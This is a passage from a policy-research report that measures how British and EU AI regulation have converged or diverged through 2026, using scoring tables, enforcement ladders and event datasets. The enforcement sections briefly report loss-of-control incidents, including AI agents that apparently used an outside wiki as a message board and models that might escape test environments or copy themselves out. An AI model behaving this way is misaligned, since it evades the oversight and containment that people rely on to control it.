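Adding the three scores together can hide changes that offset each other. Suppose all frontier developers have promised a government that they will report incidents. This scores 1 for presence, 1 for bindingness and 3 for scope, a total of 5. The government then replaces the promise with an enforceable law for the energy sector alone, which scores 1, 3 and 1, again a total of 5. If a second government has had an enforceable law for all developers throughout (1, 3 and 3, a total of 7), the totals differ by 2 both before and after the change. But the difference was in bindingness before the change and is in scope after it.

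### The ten gaps as a checklist

In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The list is a convenient checklist because it is short and recent, and most of the gaps correspond to something in the AI Act.

Much of the EU's detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which was published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse must show this another way. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that limit.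 The Act requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for this, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

The EU scores below measure bindingness in August 2024, when the Act entered into force, and in early December 2026. The British scores are the same at both dates, and a number in brackets is the score if the October clause takes effect. Companies' promises at international summits do not count, because the companies made the same promises to both sides.

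| Gap | EU arrangement in late 2026 | EU score | British arrangement in late 2026 | British score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable risk | The Act defines systemic risk; companies set their own limits under the Code | 2 → 2 | None | 0 |
| Statutory access to models | The Commission can demand access, including to source code | 2 → 3 | AISI gets access by agreement | 1 (2) |
| Independent verification | The Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions | 2 → 2 | AISI tests by agreement | 1 |
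| Controls on internal use, training and containment | The Code requires safeguards throughout a model's life | 2 → 2 | None | 0 |
| Safety evidence before release | The Code requires a report to the AI Office around the time of release | 2 → 2 | None | 0 |
| Incident reporting | Developers must report serious incidents | 2 → 3 | None for AI developers | 0 (2) |
| Power to stop | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 2 → 3 | None | 0 |
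| Safeguards for irreversible release | The ordinary duties also cover open models with systemic risk | 1 → 1 | None | 0 |
| Liability and redress | Product liability law, with a new directive that covers software | 1 → 2 | General product liability law | 1 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | The EU's whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act | 2 → 3 | General whistleblower law | 1 |
| Total | | 18 → 23 | | 4 (7) |

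The new product liability directive scores 2 because it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. These scores, like the grades for speeches, are one person's judgement, and someone else could easily put several of them a point higher or lower.

The total gap in bindingness between Britain and the EU grew from 14 points in 2024 to 19 in December 2026, because EU rules that were written but not yet enforceable in 2024 have since become enforceable. If the British clause takes effect, the gap will fall to 16.

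On presence, the EU had something in place for all ten items at both dates, while Britain had something for four, which the clause would raise to five. If the clause takes effect, Britain and the EU will have moved closer in presence since 2024 but further apart in bindingness.

Scope can be compared only on the four items where both sides have an arrangement. On access, the EU scores 3 and Britain scores 2, because Britain's access depends on which developers agree to it. Both score 2 on verification. Both score 3 on general liability and on whistleblower protection, because those laws apply to every company. Britain and the EU are therefore much closer in scope than in bindingness on these items.

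The access scores also leave out timing. In October, Narayan told Parliament that AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said this followed weeks of talks with the companies and the American government to keep Britain's pre-release access to the most powerful models. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access, but the Act applies mainly to models already on the market. British officials may therefore see a model earlier than EU officials, even though only the EU officials have a legal right to see it.

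The score for internal use also needs a caution, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exemption is one reason lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and it considerably narrows the EU's safeguards on internal use.

### A British list of problems

The checklist was drawn up in London and is weighted towards British concerns. Nearly all of its ten items concern the safety of the most capable models, the British government's main subject since 2023. None covers discrimination or matches the AI Act's duties to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The committee did recommend a digital rights framework, but separately from the list of gaps.

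A British checklist based on *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published two months earlier, would have given much more weight to the AI Act's rules for high-risk products, which cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. That report concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. It discussed software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee also complained that large developers can pass liability on to the less powerful organisations that use their systems.

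Scoring by the ten gaps is also unfair to Britain, which was bound to do badly because the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was listing what the country lacked. Britain's greatest strength, AISI's technical expertise, earns only two points for voluntary access and verification.

### Changes in the law since 2024

In July 2024 the new Labour government promised in its first King's Speech, which sets out the bills for a parliamentary session, to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included no AI bill. It confirmed that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would continue into the new session, as Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports.

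In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), one speaker complained that ministers were legislating on cyber security but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety". The speaker thought Britain feared impeding growth, and pointed to Europe as a place where regulation had damaged innovation. In September, Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reported that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

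The cyber bill was not originally about advanced AI. The government introduced it in November 2025, and it reached the Lords on 17 June 2026 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025). On 12 October, after the summer's incidents, Narayan said ministers were considering how the regime could better protect essential services against loss of control as well as cyber-attacks, and how organisations could report near misses. The government tabled its AI clause a week later, at what Smith describes as the last stage that allowed substantial amendments. A researcher who coded the version that reached the Lords in June would therefore miss the clause.

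Descriptions of the clause differ widely. Smith thinks that if an energy company uses an AI model, both the model and its developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. Ministers could then order the developer to test its models. Telecompaper describes the more modest aim of helping the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, and adds that ministers will consult industry on the secondary legislation. On Smith's reading, the clause could reach most frontier developers, which would score 2 or 3 for scope, but ministers could also write rules for a handful of suppliers, which would score 1. The text gives ministers wide discretion, so the scope will remain uncertain until they publish the secondary legislation.

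In December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the broader law the MPs wanted. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that Reynolds opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release because he thought Britain could lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also feared that AISI might lose its early access if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's law does this by applying its duties to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

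Smith cites some evidence on how much a law might reduce access to models. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. The difference of four percentage points suggests that the AI Act has not cut Europe off from new models, and the Act may not account for all of it. Reynolds might answer that companies would be less patient with a smaller market like Britain. The figures also cover public releases, whereas AISI depends on access before release, which a company can end without losing any customers.

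Reynolds's position is consistent with Narayan's promise in October to legislate where necessary. In the same Cabinet Office announcement, Narayan told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but this was an appeal with no penalty. Ministers were willing to legislate on AI as a threat to hospitals and power stations, but wanted to keep pre-release testing voluntary. A researcher who recorded a single British position on "AI legislation" would miss this distinction.

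Meanwhile, the EU was postponing part of its own law. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards for complying with the high-risk rules were not ready. The omnibus moved the start of those rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the new date is August 2028. The duties on models with systemic risk stayed in place.

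### Delay on one side, new powers on the other

The EU's omnibus postponed rules for high-risk products, while the British clause deals with AI as a danger to essential services. Because these are different duties, the changes don't show the two sides converging, even though Brussels is regulating less and London more.

Delta-convergence, the shrinking distance to a model policy, makes it possible to check how much each change matters. The first model is the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, with every duty enforceable. Ten items represent it here:

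- the four duties in Article 55
- the Commission's powers to demand access to a model and to restrict one
- four duties for high-risk products, on risk management, data quality, human oversight and checks before sale

Each item would score 3 for bindingness if the Act applied in full, so the model's total is 30. In August 2024 the EU scored 2 on each of the ten items, for a total of 20, because none of them applied yet. In December 2026 it scored 3 on the first six and 2 on the four postponed duties, for a total of 26. Britain scored 6 at both dates. It got one point each for voluntary evaluation and access, and one for each high-risk duty because existing laws on equality, data protection and product safety partly cover those duties. With the October clause its total would be 9.

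The second model is the committee's checklist with all ten gaps closed, which also makes 30 points.

| Distance in points | August 2024 | December 2026 | With the British clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain from the AI Act | 24 | 24 | 21 |
| EU from the AI Act | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Both distances added together | 34 | 28 | 25 |
| Gap between Britain and the EU on the Act's items | 14 | 20 | 17 |
| Britain from the checklist | 26 | 26 | 23 |
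| EU from the checklist | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Both distances added together | 38 | 33 | 30 |
| Gap between Britain and the EU on the checklist's items | 14 | 19 | 16 |

Britain and the EU show delta-convergence towards both models, because their combined distance from each one falls. But the gap between them grows under both models, even with the British clause included. The EU moved towards each model as its rules took effect, while Britain stayed where it was or moved more slowly. Reporting only the combined distance would wrongly suggest that Britain and the EU had become more alike.

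The two results differ mainly in the effect of the omnibus. When the AI Act is the model, the postponement leaves the EU 4 points short of its own law. The postponement makes no difference under the checklist, because the MPs did not include high-risk products among the ten gaps. A study that used only the British checklist would therefore miss one of the largest changes to EU AI law in 2026.

With the omnibus and the clause, the gap between Britain and the EU on the Act's items would be 17 points in December 2026, rather than the 24 it would have been without them. That is still 3 points wider than in August 2024. Four of the 7 points of narrowing will disappear when the postponed duties take effect in 2027 and 2028, unless the EU delays them again or Britain adopts similar duties.

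The result depends on the choice of items. If the Act's model contained only the four high-risk duties, the gap would be 4 points at both dates, with or without the clause. A researcher interested in discrimination would therefore report no change, while one interested in frontier models would report clear divergence.

### Equal scores and different reasons

Two reporting duties with equal scores can have different triggers. In the AI Act, a serious incident can be a death, a disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The British clause concerns cyber security. Even if ministers turned it into a duty with the same deadline and penalty as the EU's, a discriminatory system might have to be reported in the EU but not in Britain. A duty's trigger often shows what a government is worried about better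 than the action the duty requires, so researchers should compare triggers before treating two duties as the same.

A comparison of AI laws may also miss protections in existing laws. The Joint Committee on Human Rights acknowledged that many British laws may already apply to some AI systems, but found the overall picture "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. Counting only laws with "AI" in the title would therefore understate British protection, while giving every general law full marks would exaggerate it. Scoring general laws as 1 is a compromise, and researchers should test whether using 0 or 2 changes their conclusion. Here, scoring Britain 2 on the four high-risk duties would reduce the gap on the Act's items by 4 points at both dates, so the gap would still grow by 6 points.

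The cyber bill can legitimately be compared with either the EU's network security rules or its AI Act, but the two comparisons answer different questions. The bill updates British regulations of 2018 that carried out an EU directive on network security, which the EU has since replaced with a stricter one called NIS2. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that the bill is narrower than NIS2 and less prescriptive about what companies must do. According to a transcript on Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that the existing rules cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services, and that "We regulate only where we must". The bill is a lighter British version of what the EU already has in NIS2, but its new clause looks like a first step towards regulating frontier developers when compared with the AI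 Act.

Britain and the EU also started from the same directive on product liability. British product liability law dates from 1987 and implemented an EU directive of 1985, which the EU has now replaced with one that clearly covers software. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British government promised in October's Budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on a Law Commission review of product liability. Ministers have not said whether they want a right to compensation, legal duties for software companies, or both. The British score should stay at 1 until they do, because a promise to consult creates no duty.

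A statute can also reflect an old compromise. The AI Act's negotiators settled its main terms in December 2023, before AI agents were in wide use, so a duty that took effect in 2026 may be based on what they feared in 2023. Recent amendments and codes are better evidence of a government's current view. For example, the Code of Practice, which is newer than the Act, gives loss of control much more prominence than the Act's recital 110 does.

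In 2026 the EU delayed duties that protect people from harmful products but left the duties on frontier models unchanged, so its law in force that December was weighted more towards frontier risks than the drafters had planned. The delay is weak evidence of a move towards the British emphasis on those risks, because the Commission's stated reason was that standards were late, which reveals little about which dangers it thought more serious. The British amendment is somewhat better evidence of a changed framing, because ministers added loss of control to their plans for an existing bill soon after incidents of that kind.

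### What divergence trackers add

Several organisations have tracked the differences between British and EU rules since Brexit. One of the best known trackers, from the academic network UK in a Changing Europe, distinguishes *active divergence*, in which Britain changes its rules, from *passive divergence*, in which the EU changes its rules and Britain does not follow.

That distinction is useful for AI because most of the gap comes from the EU. The AI Act and the new product liability directive are examples of passive divergence, since British ministers did not have to do anything for the gap to grow. The 5-point increase on the committee's checklist comes entirely from EU rules taking effect, so a researcher who looked only at British legislation would have found no change.

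Trackers also cover many sectors and are updated regularly, so they are a good way to find relevant changes where a student of AI policy might not look, such as in product liability or network security. A researcher could use a tracker to list the duties and then check each one in the official text. The regular updates also help date each change, which matters when a bill goes through several versions in a year.

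Trackers are less suitable for measuring convergence. They usually have one entry for each change, so a minor amendment may count as much as the whole AI Act. Ten entries in one year and five in the next would not show that the gap had narrowed, or even that it was growing more slowly. Trackers also tend to start from the rules Britain inherited when it left the EU's single market at the end of 2020. For network security and product liability, this means the two sides started with nearly identical rules. The EU had no law on general-purpose AI models at the time, so the two sides never had a shared rule to move away from, and they have differed since the first such rule appeared.

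## Recording what is enforced and what companies do

The EU's bindingness score rose once the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Researchers also have to record individual cases, because the score does not show which companies officials contact or which dangers they ask about first.

### A ladder of enforcement

The table lists seven steps authorities can take to put pressure on a company, from the mildest to the most severe. It also gives the closest British equivalents under data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces, and under the Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces.

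| Step | EU, general-purpose models | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The Code of Practice | ICO and Ofcom guidance on AI |
| Informal contact | Talks with the AI Office | Letters and meetings |
| Request for information | Article 91 of the AI Act | Information notice |
| Formal investigation | Proceedings that may lead to a fine | Investigation by the ICO or Ofcom |
| Binding order | Article 93 | ICO enforcement notice; Ofcom decision requiring changes |
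| Fine | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Up to 4 percent or £17.5 million (ICO); up to 10 percent or £18 million (Ofcom) |
| Withdrawal from the market | Article 93 | Court order to block a service |

Researchers cannot average these steps, just as they cannot average grades. Answering a request for information takes a few weeks of lawyers' time at a large company, while withdrawing a model could make the company lose its customers across a continent.

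Authorities can also skip steps. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation that sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to demand information or access to a model before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also impose interim measures before then if an initial look at the evidence suggests a breach. A company can sometimes avoid an order, because, as Cornelißen explains, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue first, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Recording every step in a case is therefore better than recording only the most severe one.

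### Building the event dataset

In an event dataset, each row is one step by one authority against one company, or one group of companies, over one risk. It needs at least six fields:

| Field | What to record | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the authority acted and, separately, when it announced this | Using the date of a news article |
| Authority | The body that took the step | Crediting "the EU" with a national regulator's case |
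| Legal basis | The article or statute, or "none" | Leaving out voluntary contact |
| Target | The company, or the number of companies | Assuming that every recipient got the same questions |
| Risk addressed | The harm officials asked about | Copying the subject of the statute |
| Outcome | The step reached, and anything the company changed | Treating an open case as a finding of guilt |

News reports use the word "investigation" loosely, so the outcome field should record the legal step the regulators have taken. If a newspaper says that regulators are investigating a company but they have only written to ask it for information, the right entry is "request for information".

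Raw counts also need a denominator, because authorities supervise different numbers of companies and have had their powers for different lengths of time. A simple rate is

r = cases / (companies covered × years of power)

Suppose one authority supervises 300 companies and sends 30 requests in a year, a rate of 0.1 requests per company per year. Another supervises 10 companies and sends 6 requests in six months, a rate of 1.2. The first authority sent five times as many requests but is far less active per company.

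The right denominator depends on the risk. For copyright, it would include every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU, but for loss of control it would include only the few whose models pose systemic risk. Ofcom has estimated that the Online Safety Act covers more than 100,000 services, but most of them have little to do with AI, so dividing Ofcom's AI cases by that number would greatly understate how actively it enforces the Act on AI.

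The share of companies with known incidents that received EU requests can also be measured. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed incidents in 2026, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) adds Meta to the companies whose models were involved in hacking. According to press reports, two of these four, OpenAI and Anthropic, received EU requests about such incidents. That would be a rate of one in two, though the Commission may have written to the others without announcing it.

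### The first EU requests

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August. The date of the first requests for information is harder to establish, but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent them on 24 August. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know.

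His date fits Virkkunen's account. She told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, in an interview published on Wednesday 26 August (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission confirmed the requests again at its midday briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The best entries are therefore 24 August for the sending and 26 August for the announcement. The other reported dates, 29 August and 1 September, are too late for either event.

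The requests had two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. Borak reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Euractiv gives the same number for the copyright strand alone, and says only that some developers of the "most advanced" models received safety questions. If Euractiv is right, most recipients had to answer questions about copyright, and far fewer about safety and security.

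| Strand | Who received it | What the Commission asked |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Some developers of the most advanced models | How they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice, how they monitor use after release |
| Copyright and transparency | More than 30 companies | How they comply with EU copyright rules |

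The Commission sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Anyone can check for a published summary in minutes, whereas specialists need much longer to find out whether a company can contain its models. A simple count is therefore not good evidence that the EU worried more about authors' royalties than about runaway AI.

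The August list of recipients can also mislead, because a company missing from it may have been under more scrutiny than one on it. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Cornelißen likewise reports that the requests went mainly to companies without informal contact with the AI Office.

Some risks are also hard to code with the five frames used for the speeches. Copyright fits none of them, so it needs its own code. The questions about theft fit two of them, because Virkkunen said that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop "humans or AI" from stealing a model. Theft by a person counts as misuse, while a model copying itself out of a laboratory counts as loss of control.

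She described the safety questions differently in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports her telling the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. These were apparently the same letters she had explained in August mainly in terms of theft. Her emphasis moved towards loss of control, but the questions may not have changed. A researcher should code the letters themselves if they become public, and treat officials' summaries of them as rhetoric.

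### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents. In September, the Commission would not say whether the companies had received formal requests. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc dates the requests to October and adds that the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

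This was still a request for information on the ladder, although Euronews called it an investigation. In early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission had not announced an order or a fine against either company.

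| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal basis | Risk addressed | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | AI Office writes to more than 30 companies | Article 91 | Copyright and transparency | Request for information |
| 24 August | AI Office writes to some developers of advanced models | Article 91 | Misuse, loss of control | Request for information |
| By 7 September | OpenAI reports an incident to the Commission | Article 55 | Loss of control | None; action by the company |
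| 9 October | Scientific Panel holds a special meeting | Article 68 | Loss of control | None; expert advice |
| October | AI Office writes to OpenAI and Anthropic | Article 91 | Loss of control | Request for information |

The two rows without a step are worth keeping. OpenAI's report, about agents that had used an outside wiki as a message board, shows a company carrying out a legal duty, which a list of penalties would leave out. But the Commission's spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay".

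The European Commission says it called the special meeting to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. This is quite good evidence of what worried the AI Office, because it chose the agenda itself and no complaint or deadline forced it to hold the meeting.

### British regulators' cases

British regulators deal with AI through laws written for other purposes. Four of their actions from 2025 and early 2026 illustrate this. Each row records one step in a case, and any later steps would have their own rows.

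| Date | Action | Legal basis | Risk addressed | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The ICO wins an appeal over its power to fine Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company | Data protection law | Collection of people's faces without their knowledge | Fine, imposed in 2022 |
| November 2025 | Ofcom fines Itai Tech, which ran a "nudification" site, £50,000 | Online Safety Act | Children's access to pornography | Fine |
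| January 2026 | Ofcom investigates the social network X | Online Safety Act | Sexual images made with the chatbot Grok | Formal investigation |
| February 2026 | The ICO investigates X and Grok's developer, xAI | Data protection law | Use of personal data to make such images | Formal investigation |

All four come under harm to rights and consumers. That reflects the regulators' powers as much as British priorities. Neither the ICO nor Ofcom is responsible for checking whether a frontier model might escape from a test, so a dataset built from their cases will rarely include loss of control, however worried ministers are about it.

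The Itai Tech case shows why the legal basis and the risk need separate fields. The company's site used AI to make people in photographs appear naked, which many would regard as its main harm, but Ofcom fined the company for not checking users' ages. A coder who followed the statute would record the risk to young visitors and miss the harm to the people in the photographs. Another coder might leave the case out because the age-check rule also applies to pornography made without AI.

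The Grok cases have the opposite problem, because two regulators acted on the same scandal under different laws. Counting both actions makes sense in a study of how active regulators are, but a study of how many dangers they respond to should link the two rows and count them as one.

The European Commission began investigating X over Grok on 26 January 2026, two weeks after Ofcom began investigating the company over the same harm. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so a dataset limited to the AI Act would leave the case out and make the EU look much less concerned about intimate images than Britain.

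The ICO's counterparts also sit outside the Commission. National authorities enforce EU data protection law, and in 2025 the Italian one fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Comparing the ICO with the AI Office would miss this fine. For rights and consumer harms, the fairest match compares the ICO and Ofcom with the Commission's platform regulators and the national data protection authorities.

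### Testing by agreement

Most British practice on frontier models happens outside the ladder. AISI tests models only by agreement, so the legal basis is "none". In late 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart published results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered how far the models could help with biology and cyber-attacks, and how well they could do software and AI development.

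AISI's tests belong in a separate table of voluntary practice. Leaving them out would make Britain appear to do nothing about frontier AI, but counting them as enforcement would be just as misleading, since AISI cannot punish a company that refuses. The table should have fields for the model, the risks tested, the time and access AISI had, whether it published the results, and whether the company changed anything. The last field matters most but will often be blank, because if AISI finds a weakness and the developer repairs it before release, neither has to tell the public.

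The EU has voluntary testing too. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Cornelißen, by 10 September 2026 ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. In 2023, only Britain had a public body doing such testing. EU testing practice has therefore moved towards Britain's, even though the gap between their laws has grown.

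Under the implementing regulation, the AI Office can demand a model's source code and weights (the numbers that training produces) and require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. AISI would need the company's consent for all of this. No public record shows that the AI Office has used these powers yet, so for now they count as law and not as practice.

### One company, two authorities

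Anthropic and OpenAI deal with both British and EU officials. If one of them gave both groups similar test results, the similarity could come from the company's ordinary procedure just as easily as from convergence between British and EU framings. A developer that has already written a safety report for a new model will find it easiest to send everyone the same one.

The authorities' questions are better evidence of how much they agree than the company's answers. Suppose AISI asks a developer 8 questions and the AI Office asks 12, with 4 in common. The overlap is 4 of 16 different questions, or 25 percent. If the developer sends both the same 200-page report, the overlap between the answers is 100 percent, and someone who saw only the reports would greatly overestimate how much the two authorities agree.

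A report that existed before either authority asked for it, or that the company also sends to governments that never requested it, reflects the company's view of the risks. Material that a company adds only after an authority complains is much more informative about that authority. For example, the AI Office rejected the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, which shows that it wanted something their usual disclosures did not contain. Publishing the follow-up questions would show what that was.

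Companies can also cause real convergence. If AISI and the AI Office both learn about a model mainly from its developer's own tests, they may both come to worry about the dangers the developer chose to test for, which would make their framings more alike. Company influence is also part of the reason the speeches of von der Leyen and Burnham grew more alike.

### What the record misses

The factory inspectorate of 1833, which Narayan uses as a precedent, had four inspectors for about 3,000 textile mills, or about 750 each. An inspector who visited one mill a day, six days a week, would have needed nearly two and a half years to cover his share.

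A researcher who counted convictions before 1833 would have found few and might have concluded that mill owners obeyed the existing laws on child labour. Any rise after 1833 could simply have come from having someone to look. The number of recorded cases is roughly

cases = breaches × chance of detection

Strong enforcement can leave as short a record of cases as no enforcement, because companies that expect to be caught behave better. For example, one hundred breaches with a 1 percent chance of detection each produce one case on average, and so do two breaches with a 50 percent chance each. Recording the number of inspections, audits and model tests alongside the cases helps to tell strong enforcement from weak or absent enforcement.

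Deterrence may also show up in what companies change. Within days of Ofcom opening its investigation, X restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people. A dataset that recorded only orders and fines would miss this. But governments in several countries were putting pressure on X at the time, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, so the change cannot be attributed to Ofcom alone.

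Much of the contact between officials and companies is confidential. The Commission did not name the companies that received its August requests, and the AI Office keeps complaints and whistleblowers' reports secret. Mätzler describes its approach before August 2026 as very cooperative, which suggests that officials and companies had many conversations that outsiders cannot count. Researchers should enter "unknown" in such cases, because a zero would wrongly imply that nothing happened.

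The EU's record is also short. By early December 2026 it had held its powers over general-purpose models for only four months, and the implementing regulation gives companies at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before they can be fined. The Digital Services Act offers a rough guide to the likely pace. The largest platforms had to comply from late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal investigation, into X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, also on X, in December 2025. If the AI Act follows the same course, a first investigation, into OpenAI or Anthropic for example, would open in December 2026 or January 2027, and a first fine would come in late 2028. The absence of fines in 2026 is therefore not evidence that the Commission takes loss of control lightly.

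Finally, regulators may choose cases that they can win quickly. Ofcom could show fairly easily that Itai Tech had no proper age checks, whereas Clearview was still contesting the ICO's 2022 fine in court more than three years later. An authority with few staff and a new law has good reason to begin with clear breaches, as the AI Office did with missing summaries of training data. Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing is one of the hardest questions the Commission could have taken on. Its pursuit of OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore stronger evidence that it is concerned about loss of control than the same number of letters about copyright would be that it is concerned about authors.

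## Whether rhetoric, law or practice is the right indicator

Between 2023 and 2026, British and EU speeches about the dangers of AI became more alike, while their laws on frontier models moved further apart. Anyone who wants a single answer has to justify giving one kind of evidence more weight than another, or find a sound way to combine them.

### Talk, decisions, practice and results

Students of public management had a similar problem in the 1990s. Some believed that governments everywhere were replacing traditional bureaucracy with markets, contracts and performance targets, while others saw lasting national differences. Pollitt (2001), in *Clarifying Convergence*, argued that similarity and difference could exist side by side, because people were using one word for four things:

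- *Discursive convergence*: more and more people talk and write about the same concepts.
- *Decisional convergence*: governments publicly adopt the same techniques or forms of organisation.
- *Practice convergence*: public bodies begin to work in more similar ways.
- *Results convergence*: the effects of their work become more similar.

Convergence can stop at any of these stages. Britain adopted a citizen's charter, a set of promises about public services, in 1991, and Italy adopted one in 1993. The Italian government had to relaunch its charter in 1995, and in 1998 most Italians still could not remember hearing of it. Britain and Italy would have looked the same in a table of countries with charters.

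Pollitt hypothesised that convergence declines sharply from talk to decisions, then to practice and finally to results. He offered this as a claim to be tested, since he had little information on practice and even less on results. The World Bank's *30 years of public management reforms* describes the same pattern, in which talk is often much more ambitious than the decisions that follow, and governments then carry out only part of what they decided.

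For AI, speeches and strategies are talk. Statutes, mandates and announced budgets are decisions, while model tests, filled posts and enforcement are practice. Results might include fewer escaped AI agents or fewer discriminatory hiring decisions, but it is too early to compare these. Pollitt notes that the results of a major reform usually take three years or more to become clear, and the EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026. Many of the same models are sold in both places, so an accident at an American laboratory is little evidence of whether British or EU policy works better.

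In Britain and the EU, talk has converged and law has diverged, but testing has converged too, because the EU's cybersecurity agency now tests frontier models by agreement, as AISI does. Convergence therefore doesn't decline steadily from talk to law to practice. Pollitt's scheme allows for this, since he mentions agencies that finally learn to run a system just as politicians are choosing a different one.

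He also warned that researchers study decisions too much because governments publicise them, which he expected to exaggerate convergence. For Britain and the EU, the same habit would exaggerate divergence, because statutes are easy to collect and the two sides differ most in their statutes.

### Three arguments and their weak premises

The case for each indicator has one fairly safe premise and one doubtful one.

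| Indicator | Safer premise | Weaker premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetoric | A framing is the way a government selects and presents risks, and it does this in speeches and strategies | Ministers' words reflect the government's view more than the audience or occasion | Similar speeches show similar framings |
| Law | Binding duties cost a government time and political support | Governments accept that cost for the dangers they take most seriously, and only for those | Similar duties show similar framings |
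| Practice | Officials have too few staff to pursue everything | They choose cases by how serious they think the danger is | Similar cases show similar framings |

Ministers' words do not always mainly reflect the government's view. If they did, a minister would describe the same dangers to every audience, but Narayan did not in his speeches to company founders and on AI safety.

But a study of convergence can manage with a weaker premise. Suppose each side's measured emphasis is its real emphasis plus an effect of the audience:

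measured gap = real gap + difference between the two audience effects

If that difference is the same in 2023 and 2026, it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one gap from the other. British and EU speakers can therefore both tailor their words to their audiences without distorting the comparison, as long as each does so to the same extent at both dates. Matching documents by genre and occasion makes this much more plausible but cannot guarantee it.

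Critics also object that officials risk little by what they say, but some statements are riskier than others. A minister who warns investors about loss of control may annoy them, while the same warning at a safety conference carries no such risk. Researchers could mark passages in which speakers tell an audience something unwelcome, and check whether the gap between British and EU framings narrows there too.

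Officials' statements about enforcement are still rhetoric. Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, said in September 2026 that "The AI Act is fully enforced", as Cornelißen reports. But the high-risk rules were not due to apply until December 2027, and the Commission had not fined any developer of a general-purpose model. His remark is good evidence of how the Commission wanted to appear, but not of how far it was enforcing the Act.

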